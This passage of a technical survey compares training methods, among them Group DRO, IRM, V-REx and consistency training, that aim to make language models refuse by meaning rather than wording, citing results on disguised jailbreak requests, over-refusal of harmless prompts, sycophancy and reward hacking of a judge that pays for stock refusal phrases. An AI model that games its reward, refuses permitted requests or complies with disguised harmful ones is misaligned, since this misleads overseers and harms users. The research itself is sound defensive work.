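Sagawa and colleagues saw this happen on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair data in which negation words were the confound. After 20 passes through the data, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 99.0% on the training set and 66.4% on the test set, where average-loss training reached 65.7%. Their results on bird photographs fit the explanation less well. Both methods classified every training image correctly, yet worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% with Group DRO and 60.0% with average-loss training. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly, despite this considerable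 difference of 17 points. Presumably Group DRO's weights influenced what the network learned before its losses vanished.

The remedy is to keep the model from fitting its training data perfectly. One way is an ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. For the bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. Group DRO's accuracy in the worst test group rose to 84.6%, while average-loss training's fell to 21.3%. A network that cannot fit every training example has to make some errors, and under the average loss it makes them in the rarest group.

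The second remedy is early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the training data. Early stopping helped the language model on MultiNLI, but stronger ℓ2 penalties did not.

The third is an adjustment for group size. Small groups usually have a larger gap between training and test performance. In the strongly regularized bird model, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The adjusted objective adds an allowance that shrinks with the number of examples n_g:

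minimize over θ: max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

With C = 1, the allowance in the thousand requests is 0.20 for the 25 harmless requests with alarming wording and about 0.05 for the 475 harmless requests with plain wording. The group of 25 can therefore count as the worst even when its training loss is up to 0.15 lower than that of the group of 475. On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On photographs of faces, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8%. C needs tuning, because too large a value puts too much weight on the small groups and too little on the large ones.

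### The 2019 language-inference result

The MultiNLI experiment is the early one most like refusal training, because the confound was the presence of particular words. Sentence pairs were annotated for negation using a list of four words, and a pair counted as containing a negation if its second sentence included "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The model was BERT, which is small by today's standards.

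With early stopping after three passes, Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy in its worst group, compared with 66.0% for average-loss training. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. The 11.7-point gain in worst-group accuracy is well outside the statistical uncertainty of about 1.5 points in the worst-group figures. Fixed equal weights did no better than average-loss training, apparently because they overemphasized the rarest group.

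Three passes over the training data was the recommended length for fine-tuning BERT, so early stopping meant little more than not training longer than recommended. Refusal training is usually short too, but a much larger model may memorize the examples in a rare group in fewer passes. The experiment is a reasonable precedent for a safety guard, but a chat model raises a further difficulty.

### Comparing the losses of refusals and answers

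Taking the maximum loss over groups is meaningful only if a higher loss in a group means the model performs worse on it. This is often not true of a chat model's token loss. A refusal is short and formulaic, so most of its tokens are easy to predict. A helpful answer is long and could be worded equally well in many ways, so its tokens have a higher loss even when the model answers correctly.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how far this can distort Group DRO. Suppose refusals have 20 tokens with a loss of 0.2 each, answers have 300 tokens with a loss of 0.9 each, and the model follows the word rule. Where its decision is wrong, the first token of the target reply has a loss of 4 instead, and the remaining tokens keep the same loss. The last column gives the model's loss minus that of a reference model that decides correctly.

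| Group | Target reply | Model's decision | Loss per token | Excess loss over the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | Refusal | Right | 0.20 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain wording | Refusal | Wrong | 0.39 | 3.8 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | Answer | Wrong | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| Harmless, plain wording | Answer | Right | 0.90 | 0 |

Questions about boiled eggs have almost as high a loss per token as questions about frozen processes, although the model handles all the egg questions correctly. The plainly worded harmful requests, which the model wrongly helps with, have a much lower loss than either. One update with step size 1 would raise the weight of the egg questions from 0.25 to 0.32 and lower that of the plainly worded harmful requests to 0.19. Summing the loss over a reply's tokens instead of averaging it would increase the distortion.

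Oren and colleagues had the same problem when they trained language models for the worst case over topics. With the raw log loss, training focused almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. They therefore subtracted from the loss an estimate of how unpredictable each topic is, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. When the training data was 10% restaurant reviews and 90% news, average-loss training gave a perplexity of 43 on reviews (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text), and the corrected method lowered it by 5.5 points.

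For refusals, the corresponding quantity is the excess loss in the last column, which identifies the two groups where the model decides wrongly. It has to be summed over the whole reply. Averaged over tokens, the excess would be 0.19 for the wrongly answered requests but 0.01 for the wrongly refused ones, where the single bad token is averaged over 300 tokens. But totals are sensitive to style. If the reference model's loss on the wording of the answers is lower by only 0.02 per token, a 300-token answer gains an excess of 6, which is more than a wrong decision adds.

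The choice of reference also matters. Słowik and Bottou subtract a constant r_g from each group's loss:

minimize over θ: max over g of [ L_g(θ) − r_g ]

They suggest setting r_g to the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained on group g alone. This works for the wording of replies, but it cannot measure how hard it is to decide whether to refuse. All requests in a group share a harm label, so a model trained only on one group would learn to always refuse or always comply, and would make no errors on that group. A useful reference for the decision has to come from a model trained on harmful and harmless requests together.

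A more direct solution is to calculate group losses from the decision alone. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, define a score that could serve this purpose. Their models first restate the underlying request and then reply. Where the reply begins, the score compares the likeliest token that opens a refusal with the likeliest token that opens an answer:

s(x) = max over refusal tokens of ℓ(token) − max over answer tokens of ℓ(token)

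Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, and a positive s means that the model leans towards refusing. Wu and colleagues use s to penalize inconsistent decisions about the same request in different disguises, and they contrast this with minimizing worst-group risk. But Group DRO could also use s. The loss could be, for example, log(1 + exp(−s)) on harmful requests and log(1 + exp(s)) on harmless ones, and it would then no longer depend on the length of the reply.

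This combination appears to be untested, and it has weaknesses. A reply can open with an apology and then comply, or open helpfully and then refuse. Safe partial answers, which newer models often give, fit neither list of tokens. The objective would also still need the ordinary token loss, because the decision loss does not train what the model writes after the first word.

Raw token losses do not always point to the wrong group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, used them to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that recommends products based on a customer's past purchases. Ordinary fine-tuning had made the model depend too much on the fixed task description and the opening tokens of product names. Nearly 80% of its top recommendations came from the fifth of products that these cues favoured most. The researchers hid the purchase history, measured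 how predictable each target token remained, and grouped the tokens accordingly. Groups with higher losses then received larger weights:

q_g = exp(L_g/τ) / Σ exp(L_h/τ)

NDCG@10, a standard ranking score, was on average 24% higher than with the best competing method, though the absolute scores were low. For toys, the score was 0.0203, compared with 0.0158 for ordinary fine-tuning. A very small τ, which puts nearly all the weight on the worst group, led to overfitting.

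The raw losses were useful in that experiment because every target was a product name, so the groups where the shortcut failed were also the ones with high losses. In refusal training, much of the difference in loss between groups would come from the type of reply. Other work has applied Group DRO to safety training, notably Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, which groups examples by how easily later fine-tuning undoes what the model learned, not by how requests are worded.

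### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Preference training avoids part of the comparability problem, because its loss compares two replies to the same prompt. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined it with a worst-group objective. (The abbreviation GRPO, which they use, more often refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning method.) They start from direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, let

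h = log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference copy. The DPO loss is −log σ(β · h), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to h. It falls as the model comes to favour the chosen reply more than the reference does. The group-robust version minimizes the highest average DPO loss in any group, with group weights that grow exponentially as in Group DRO.

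For refusals, the chosen reply to a harmful request would be a refusal and the rejected reply an answer, and for a harmless request they would be swapped. At the start of training, π equals π_ref and h is zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69, in every group, however long the replies are. The groups' losses could still diverge later for reasons unrelated to wording, since it may be easier to make a long answer less probable than more probable.

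Ramesh and colleagues suggest that groups could represent helpful and harmful instances, but in their main experiment with a language model they trained Gemma-2B on opinion survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a variant with a squared loss, (h − 1/(2β))², which is less prone to overfitting. The worst-off country had a lower loss and a higher accuracy than with the ordinary version of the same method. Most of the weight went to two countries for which the model had performed poorly before preference training. According to the paper, the method offers little advantage when groups are of similar size and difficulty, and it can make average performance worse. The four groups of requests differ greatly in size and probably in difficulty, so the method might help with them.

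Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, which makes sense when people in different countries want different answers. Refusal training cannot do the same. If the prompt included a label marking the request as harmful and plainly worded, the model could make the right decision from the label alone and would not learn to recognize harm. Refusal training can therefore use the group only to calculate the weights.

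### Shifts within a group

Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the training examples in each group are representative of that group. This is a strong assumption when there are only 25 harmless requests in alarming wording. If most of them are about computing, a model can learn to accept "kill" when its object is a process, and still refuse to explain how to kill time or shoot a film.

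Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend the worst case to changes of this kind. An ambiguity set is the collection of data distributions for which training prepares the model. Theirs is hierarchical because the proportions of the groups can change, and so can the distribution within each group. Let z(x) be the network's internal representation of example x just before the final layer. In practice the method minimizes

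max over q of Σ q_g · E_g[ max of loss(z′, y) over all z′ within distance ε/√n_g of z(x) ]

where E_g is the average over group g. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's representation in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has gone beyond the permitted distance, and then updates the group weights and the parameters as before. The distance is larger for small groups, whose examples are less likely to be representative. In the thousand requests it would be ε/5 for the group of 25 and about ε/22 for the group of 475.

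To test the method, Jo and colleagues altered a standard set of face photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair. The smallest group, blond men, wore no glasses in the training images and always wore glasses in the test images. This change removed much of Group DRO's benefit, lowering its worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 59.8%. The new method raised it to 72.1%, recovering less than half of the loss, and lowered average accuracy by about one point. On the original data, the new method's worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, only slightly better than Group DRO's.

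Jo and colleagues ran all their experiments on images and leave text to future work. Refusals could be a difficult case because the method assumes that the label stays the same when a representation moves a little. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one noun and may lie close together in a model that relies on wording. A large ε could then train the model to answer the second question because it resembles the first.

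### Should both kinds of error count equally?

A third rule for the thousand requests wrongly refuses 30% of the harmless requests with alarming wording and makes no other errors. The table compares it with the meaning rule, which gets 10% of every group wrong.

| | Meaning rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 50 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50 of 500 | 7.5 of 500 |
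| Average error | 10% | 0.75% |
| Worst-group error | 10% | 30% |

The meaning rule has the lowest worst-group error. But most developers would surely choose the third rule, which refuses fewer harmless requests overall and never helps with a harmful one. Its only disadvantage is that it refuses five more requests in one group of 25.

The meaning rule would make fewer errors than the third rule if more than a third of traffic were harmless requests with alarming wording. The third rule errs on 30% of those requests, so above that share its overall error rate exceeds 10%. For the system administrators, half of whose questions are about killing processes and attacking their own servers, it would err 15% of the time. Minimizing worst-group error guards against every possible mixture of requests, including unusual ones like this. A developer who knows roughly what users will ask may not need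 this much protection. Fairness is another reason to minimize it, since a 30% refusal rate could fall mainly on people whose work or dialect includes wording that a model associates with harm.

But error rates don't measure how much each error matters. If answering a harmful request is k times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the meaning rule's worst weighted error is 0.1 · k and the third rule's is 0.3, so the third rule is better for any k above 3. k could be far higher than 3 for requests about weapons and below 1 for mildly rude jokes. Refusing a medical question can also do real harm. A single group of harmful requests in plain wording would include both the weapons requests and the rude jokes, so the harmful groups might need to be divided by severity.

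Słowik and Bottou argue that choosing the constants r_g amounts to stating which outcomes are acceptable. This is true even when the constants are equal. In their two-population illustration, the worst-group objective raised the minority's accuracy from 58% to 82% and lowered the majority's from 97% to 83%. Whether that is an improvement can't be settled mathematically, because it depends on how harmful the errors are and who bears them.

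Separate limits for the two errors make the choice more explicit. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, keep a model close to a helpful but unsafe reference version on ordinary instructions, subject to two conditions on the probability of a refusal:

p(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt x

p(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt x

Each training example has its own weight, which rises while the model violates the condition for that example. The method therefore needs harm labels but no wording groups. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way refused 100% of unsafe prompts that were not in the training data, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a helpfulness benchmark, fell by 5%. When the conditions only had to hold on average, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so the experiment gives little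 information about harmless requests with alarming wording.

### Mislabelled examples

An objective that emphasizes high losses also emphasizes wrong labels. Suppose 5 of the 25 requests with alarming wording that are labeled harmless are in fact harmful. A model that classified every request correctly would refuse those five, and its measured error would be 20% in this group and zero elsewhere. Group DRO would then shift weight to this group and push the model to answer the five harmful requests. Five wrong labels among the 475 requests with plain wording that are labeled harmless would produce a measured error of about 1%.

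These mistakes are most likely to end up in the small group, because harmful requests that annotators mislabel as harmless often contain alarming words, as probably happened in OR-Bench. The remedies for overfitting can make the problem worse. The adjustment C/√n_g puts even more emphasis on the smallest group. Strong regularization prevents the model from memorizing a few wrong labels, so it can fit them only by changing how it treats similar requests, some of which are harmful.

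The bird photographs contain this type of error, with three land bird species labeled "waterbird." When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Part of this rise may come from fairer scoring rather than better training.

Averaging within groups limits the effect of a single wrong label. Oren and colleagues note that a worst case over arbitrary sets of sentences can favour ungrammatical ones, and they chose topics as groups partly to avoid this. Hounie and colleagues impose conditions on each example separately, so a wrong label can affect those conditions more. To address this, they let the limit for an example loosen by an amount u, with a penalty of β · u², so that an outlier's condition can stay partly unsatisfied. A smaller β reduces the penalty for loosening, but in their safety experiment it also led to fewer refusals of unsafe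 prompts.

Słowik and Bottou recommend training a model on each group alone, and investigating any group with unacceptable results, before using a worst-group objective. For refusals, this check would miss the wrong labels, because a model trained only on requests labelled harmless would answer all of them. Reading the requests with the highest losses is a better check, and takes a few minutes for a group of 25.

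## Penalizing differences across phrasings

Group DRO trains a model to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, whereas an invariance penalty discourages the model from behaving differently in situations that the developer thinks it should treat alike.

The term "invariance" refers to three different requirements. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a single classifier to be the best possible in every environment, where an environment is a subset of the data, such as one source. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) requires the risk (the average loss) to be equal in every environment. Consistency training requires the same response to two phrasings of one request. Only consistency training compares responses to individual requests, as the counterfactual test for wording does. IRM and V-REx, like the test of equal refusal rates discussed earlier, can miss cases where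 rewording reverses individual responses in opposite directions and the changes cancel out.

### One best classifier for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019. They split a model into a representation Φ, which turns a request into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a verdict. If R_e is the risk in environment e, the objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

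Features should pass this test if their relation to the label is stable and fail if it is accidental. Suppose a developer has requests from two sources, and half of each source's requests have alarming wording. In source A, 95% of the alarming requests and 30% of the plain ones are harmful. In source B, the shares are 75% and 10%. A classifier that uses only the wording should assign higher probabilities of harm in source A than in source B. No single classifier of this kind is best for both sources, so IRM rules out a representation that consists of wording alone.

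This constraint is too hard to enforce exactly in a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number w and penalizes the model if moving w away from 1 would change the risk:

minimize over Φ: Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

This is a much weaker test, because a model that uses only wording can pass it. Suppose a model gives every alarming request an 82.5% probability of harm and every plain request 17.5%. In source A, where 95% of alarming requests and 30% of plain requests are harmful, more extreme outputs would improve its predictions for alarming requests and worsen them for plain requests by the same amount. In source B the two effects are reversed and also cancel. The slope is therefore zero in both sources, and so is the penalty. A language model has thousands of such word features to adjust, while each source adds only one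 condition.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this gap between the full and practical versions makes IRM miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems modeled on the examples that motivated the method. IRM can then generalize worse than average-loss training. Even when it finds the right invariance, it can choose a suboptimal predictor because the loss may vary between environments. Kamath and colleagues also found IRM extremely fragile to sampling, which is a serious weakness for the thousand requests, where 25 harmless requests with alarming wording would have to be split between two sources.

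A different problem with the full version of IRM is that it would reject the meaning rule's verdict as a feature, just as it rejects wording. The same verdict implies a different probability of harm in each source. In the two-source example, 62.5% of the requests in source A are harmful, against 42.5% in source B. The meaning rule has an error rate of 10%, so about 94% of the requests it classifies as harmful in source A are harmful, against 87% in source B. Sampling both sources so that they contain the same share of harmful requests would remove the difference.

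### Equal risk in every environment

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, drops the requirement about classifiers and looks only at the risks:

minimize: (mean of R_e over environments) + λ · (variance of R_e over environments)

The result for the thousand requests depends almost entirely on how the developer divides them into environments. Splitting by wording puts 475 alarming requests in one environment and 525 plain ones in the other. The word rule gets 25 of the 475 alarming requests wrong (5.3%) and 50 of the 525 plain ones (9.5%). With the environments weighted equally, its mean risk is 7.4% and its variance is 0.00045. The meaning rule has a risk of 10% in both environments, so its variance is zero. The meaning rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective only if λ exceeds (0.100 − 0.074)/0.00045, or about 57.

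The table repeats the calculation for other divisions. The two sources in it contain 500 requests each, half of them harmful.

| Environments | Risks of the word rule | V-REx favours the meaning rule if λ is |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming and plain wording | 5.3%, 9.5% | above 57 |
| Harmful and harmless | 10%, 5% | above 40 |
| Two sources, exceptions to the word rule spread evenly | 7.5%, 7.5% | (never) |
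| Two sources, 70 of the 75 exceptions in one | 1%, 14% | above 5.9 |
| The four groups | 0%, 100%, 100%, 0% | any value, even 0 |

The V-REx penalty cannot discourage reliance on wording if wording predicts harm equally strongly in every source. The wording-only model in the IRM example gets 17.5% of requests wrong in both sources, so V-REx does not penalize it either. If the four groups are the environments, the penalty is unnecessary because weighting them equally already favours the meaning rule, as in balanced sampling. V-REx is more useful when only the source of each request is known and wording predicts harm more strongly in some sources than in others.

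Each source should also contain both labels. Suppose all the harmful requests come from a collection of attacks and all the harmless ones from a question-and-answer site. A model could learn to recognize the collection's style and refuse everything that resembles it. It would make no errors on either source, so the variance would be zero and IRM's condition would also be met. If both sources were half harmful, the same rule would get half of each source wrong. The four groups contain one label each, but V-REx can still use them because each label appears with both kinds of wording. IRM cannot use them, because the best classifier within a group of harmful requests refuses everything, whatever the features.

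Equal risk is not always desirable. A rule that wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests with alarming wording, and makes no other errors, is at least as good as the meaning rule in every group and better in three. But its risks are unequal, so with the four groups as environments, the meaning rule scores better under V-REx whenever λ is above 40. The two rules would tie under group DRO, since both have a worst-group error of 10%.

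IRM and V-REx, like Group DRO, fail when the model memorizes the training data, because the slopes and variance they penalize vanish along with the training loss. The DomainBed benchmark tests whether such methods improve at all on well-tuned ordinary training in practice.

### Anchoring the penalty

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains the only direct test of V-REx on safety training, and also proposes a replacement for it. The environments in this test are prompt formats. For some formats, such as multiple-choice questions, a simple program can check the answer. For open-ended prompts, training relies on another model as a judge, which can be wrong or easy to fool.

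Let R_a be the risk on the checkable prompts, called anchors, and R_o the risk on the open-ended ones. With two environments, V-REx minimizes

½ (R_a + R_o) + (λ/4) · (R_a − R_o)²

If the model does better on the anchors, it can close the gap by improving on open-ended prompts or by getting worse on anchors. When the anchor risk R_a rises slightly and the open-ended risk R_o stays the same, the objective changes at the rate ½ − (λ/2)(R_o − R_a). This rate is negative if λ is greater than 1/(R_o − R_a), so getting worse on the anchors then lowers the objective. Wang and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, some change to the network's parameters lowers the objective by worsening anchor performance, provided the gradients of the two risks are not parallel and the anchor risk's gradient is not zero.

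When the thousand requests are split by wording, the word rule's risks differ by 4.3 percentage points, so the same formula gives a threshold of 1/0.043, or about 23. V-REx favours the meaning rule only when λ is above 57. Any λ large enough to favour the meaning rule therefore also rewards small steps that add errors among the alarming requests, where the word rule does better.

Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), the proposed replacement, penalizes only the open-ended formats:

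Σ over open formats c: (R_c − stop[R_a])²

The stop-gradient operator, written stop[·], makes training treat the anchor's risk as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce the penalty by raising that risk. Anchor performance can still change, because all formats share parameters. The penalty also applies when the open-ended risk is lower than the anchor's. This is deliberate, since a judge's score above verified performance may mean the model is exploiting the judge. But a model that really did better on open-ended prompts would incur the same penalty.

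The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics tasks using GRPO and GSPO, two reinforcement learning methods that score several replies to each prompt against one another. The safety tasks came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Each request appeared in checkable formats and in open-ended versions that disguise it. The researchers measured accuracy on single prompts as well as group accuracy, the share of requests for which the model handled every version correctly. New prompts came from different models and generation procedures than the familiar ones.

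| Safety training | Familiar prompts, accuracy | Familiar prompts, group accuracy | New prompts, accuracy | New prompts, group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.92% | 71.15% | 73.04% | 13.73% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.15% | 35.40% | 62.25% | 8.82% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.46% | 84.62% | 88.24% | 60.78% |
| GSPO | 97.02% | 70.19% | 70.59% | 16.67% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 85.80% | 33.20% | 67.16% | 12.75% |
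| GSPO with AIR | 99.81% | 98.08% | 93.14% | 63.73% |

V-REx halved group accuracy on familiar prompts. AIR raised it, and improved results on new prompts by much more. The penalties had less effect in mathematics, where a program can check most answers. Group accuracy on familiar problems was 64.60% with GRPO alone, 60.71% with V-REx and 63.72% with AIR.

The comparison with V-REx may not be fair. Wang and colleagues tried a range of weights for AIR and settled on 0.0008, but they report neither a weight nor any tuning for V-REx. The weight also matters for their explanation of its failure. Rewards in the experiment range from −2 to 3.75, so the gap between two formats is at most 5.75, and the theorem applies only to weights above 1/5.75, or 0.17. If V-REx used a weight similar to AIR's, something else must have caused the decline. (This is a rough comparison, since the loss used in practice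 scales its terms differently from the formula.)

The safety evaluation also contains no harmless requests with alarming wording, so a model could do well on the open-ended part by refusing every prompt. The results show that anchoring makes refusals of harmful requests more stable, but not how it affects over-refusal.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to a lexical confound. The researchers replaced the judge for open-ended prompts with a rule that gave full reward to any reply containing stock refusal phrases. The model trained with GRPO learned to earn this reward without becoming safer by a stricter judge's standard. The model trained with AIR also earned the reward, but the anchors kept its behaviour much safer. A small amount of reliable supervision can limit the damage from a reward that depends on wording.

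### Training on the model's own answer to another phrasing

Consistency training needs no environments. It needs pairs of prompts that should get the same response. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its general form as the expected value of

d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two presentations of the request x, f is some aspect of the model's behaviour, and d measures how much the two results differ.

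In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions of consistency training on requests that the model refuses when they are plain but answers when they are disguised. For output consistency training, which Chua and colleagues had introduced to reduce bias, Irpan's team recorded the model's refusal of the plain request and then fine-tuned the model to give the same reply to the disguised one. Because this uses the ordinary supervised loss, it amounts to average-loss training on extra examples whose target replies the model wrote itself.

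Activation consistency training works on the network's internal state instead. If h is the vector of activations at one layer and one token, the loss is the average over layers and shared tokens of

‖ h(disguised prompt) − stop[h₀(plain prompt)] ‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before training. Matching all token positions made training unstable, so the researchers compared only the tokens that both prompts have in common at the end.

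The table shows results for three models. ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, which are disguised here. The other two columns give the share of harmless requests that each model answered, first in XSTest and then among WildJailbreak prompts that resemble attacks.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | XSTest, harmless answered | WildJailbreak, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
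| Gemma 2 27B, before | 71.3% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| Output consistency | 3.5% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Activation consistency | 13.5% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Output consistency | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation consistency | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

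Output consistency training stopped far more attacks than activation consistency training, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The tests of harmless requests were small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. The drop in Gemini's answer rate on WildJailbreak is well outside the margin of error, unlike its drops on XSTest. Activation consistency training had little effect on over-refusal, but it left most of the attacks working on every model except Gemma 2.

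The increase in over-refusal is unsurprising because every training pair trains the model to refuse. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples. They did not try to prevent over-refusal, but they expect that adding harmless examples would prevent it. Their rule for choosing the final model also favoured large safety gains. Some other settings had a smaller effect on both attacks and harmless requests.

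Training the model on its own replies was not clearly better than training it on another model's. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from its predecessor, it answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 73.1% when they used its own replies. However, more of the ClearHarm attacks succeeded with the predecessor's refusals (11.2% compared with 2.9%).

### Comparing replies during training

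Output consistency training fixes the target replies before it starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own reply y to the disguised prompt x′ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then rates each token as if the prompt had been the plain request x. The loss for token t is

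log π(y_t | x′, earlier tokens) − log π₀(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy. The loss is high when the model writes something that the copy, which sees only the plain request, would be unlikely to write. Averaged over the model's replies, it estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

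The researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Before any defence, the attacker succeeded on at least 94% of harmful behaviours. After output consistency training, it succeeded on 16.9% against Qwen3-4B, 12.0% against Qwen3-8B and 0% against gpt-oss-20b. These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its main text gives lower ones for the two Qwen models. After on-policy training, the attacker succeeded on at most 1.2%.

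Han and colleagues report that output consistency training caused significantly more over-refusal than on-policy training on gpt-oss-20b, where both methods stopped every attack. Output consistency training lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 62.6% to 3.5%, while on-policy training lowered it only to 57.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model trained for output consistency was presumably refusing or failing to give a usable answer most of the time.

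The capability losses were nonetheless larger than "minimal capability degradation" suggests. With on-policy training, Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on the science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a mathematics test. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B followed all the instructions in 68.4% of prompts, down from 84.3%.

The study directly measured responses to harmless requests in a different task, which trained models to mention relevant safety facts. Two models answered harmless questions about the same subjects at least as well after on-policy training as before, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it began refusing questions related to a few of the facts. All the pairs for training against disguised attacks started from harmful requests, as in the work by Irpan and colleagues, so they included no examples of harmless requests that the model should keep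 answering.

### Ignoring an assigned role

A user can also disguise a request by asking the model to play a character. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, call their goal persona-invariant alignment: for a harmful request, the probability of a safe reply should not depend on the character. They add three losses together. One is the direct preference optimization loss for harmful requests, and another is supervised training on ordinary and harmless requests. The third is a consistency penalty:

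KL( stop[π(· | request)] ‖ π(· | character, request) )

Because of the stop-gradient, the penalty pulls replies given with a persona towards those given without one, but not the reverse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone gives the model no signal to distinguish safe from harmful behaviour, so they include the other two losses.

The share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with characters that had not appeared in training fell from 60.1% to 5.4%. Without the consistency penalty, it fell to 9.9%, so most of the improvement came from the preference and supervised training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 30.2% to 5.2% with the penalty and to 7.2% without it.

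Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% on average for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama. The supervised data included harmless prompts from OR-Bench. With supervised training alone, the refusal rate was much higher for Qwen (19.7%) but slightly lower for Llama (15.8%). The 9.1% and 17.9% rates are for the complete method, so they don't show how much of the increase the consistency penalty caused.

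### When the copied response is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to other phrasings as it responds to the reference phrasing, whatever that response is. Irpan and colleagues note that this could make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed plain requests that the model answered unsafely.

Africa and Mani tested this risk on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One group of models learned a lexical confound from restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" tended to accompany scores of 3 or 4. The test data reversed this pattern. Across 173 runs with seven kinds of consistency training, reliance on the confound fell in half of the runs. On average, it fell by 13.2 percentage points with output consistency training and rose by 9.5 with activation consistency training, but neither change was statistically significant. This is the closest evidence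 on whether consistency training removes a learned reliance on particular words, and it shows no dependable effect.

The same methods mostly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and increased sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The sycophantic models were often sycophantic even on the reference prompts, so training reinforced the habit. Consistency training also weakened refusals. On a set of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

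A correct response to one kind of pressure can be wrong for another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm and keep helping when a user repeatedly rejects its work. Its compliance with disguised harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. Output consistency training on disguised requests left compliance essentially unchanged, at 51%. Irpan and colleagues found that the same method reduced successful attacks on a model of the same family and size from 76.4% to 11.0%, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the training data and the attacks.

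For a model that follows the word rule, the correct reference phrasing depends on whether the request is harmful. The model answers "How do I stop a frozen process?" but refuses when the verb is "kill", so the plain version should be the reference. For a harmful request, the alarming version should be the reference, because the model refuses it but answers the plain one. Training the model to always copy its response to the plain version would fix over-refusal but also teach it to help with harmful requests. Choosing the reference therefore requires a harm label for each pair, even though consistency training is often described as needing few or no labels.

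### Same-meaning pairs and contrast pairs

A model that refuses everything or answers everything is perfectly consistent, so its general consistency loss is zero. The table compares four rules on two same-meaning pairs, where the responses should match, and one contrast pair, where they should differ.

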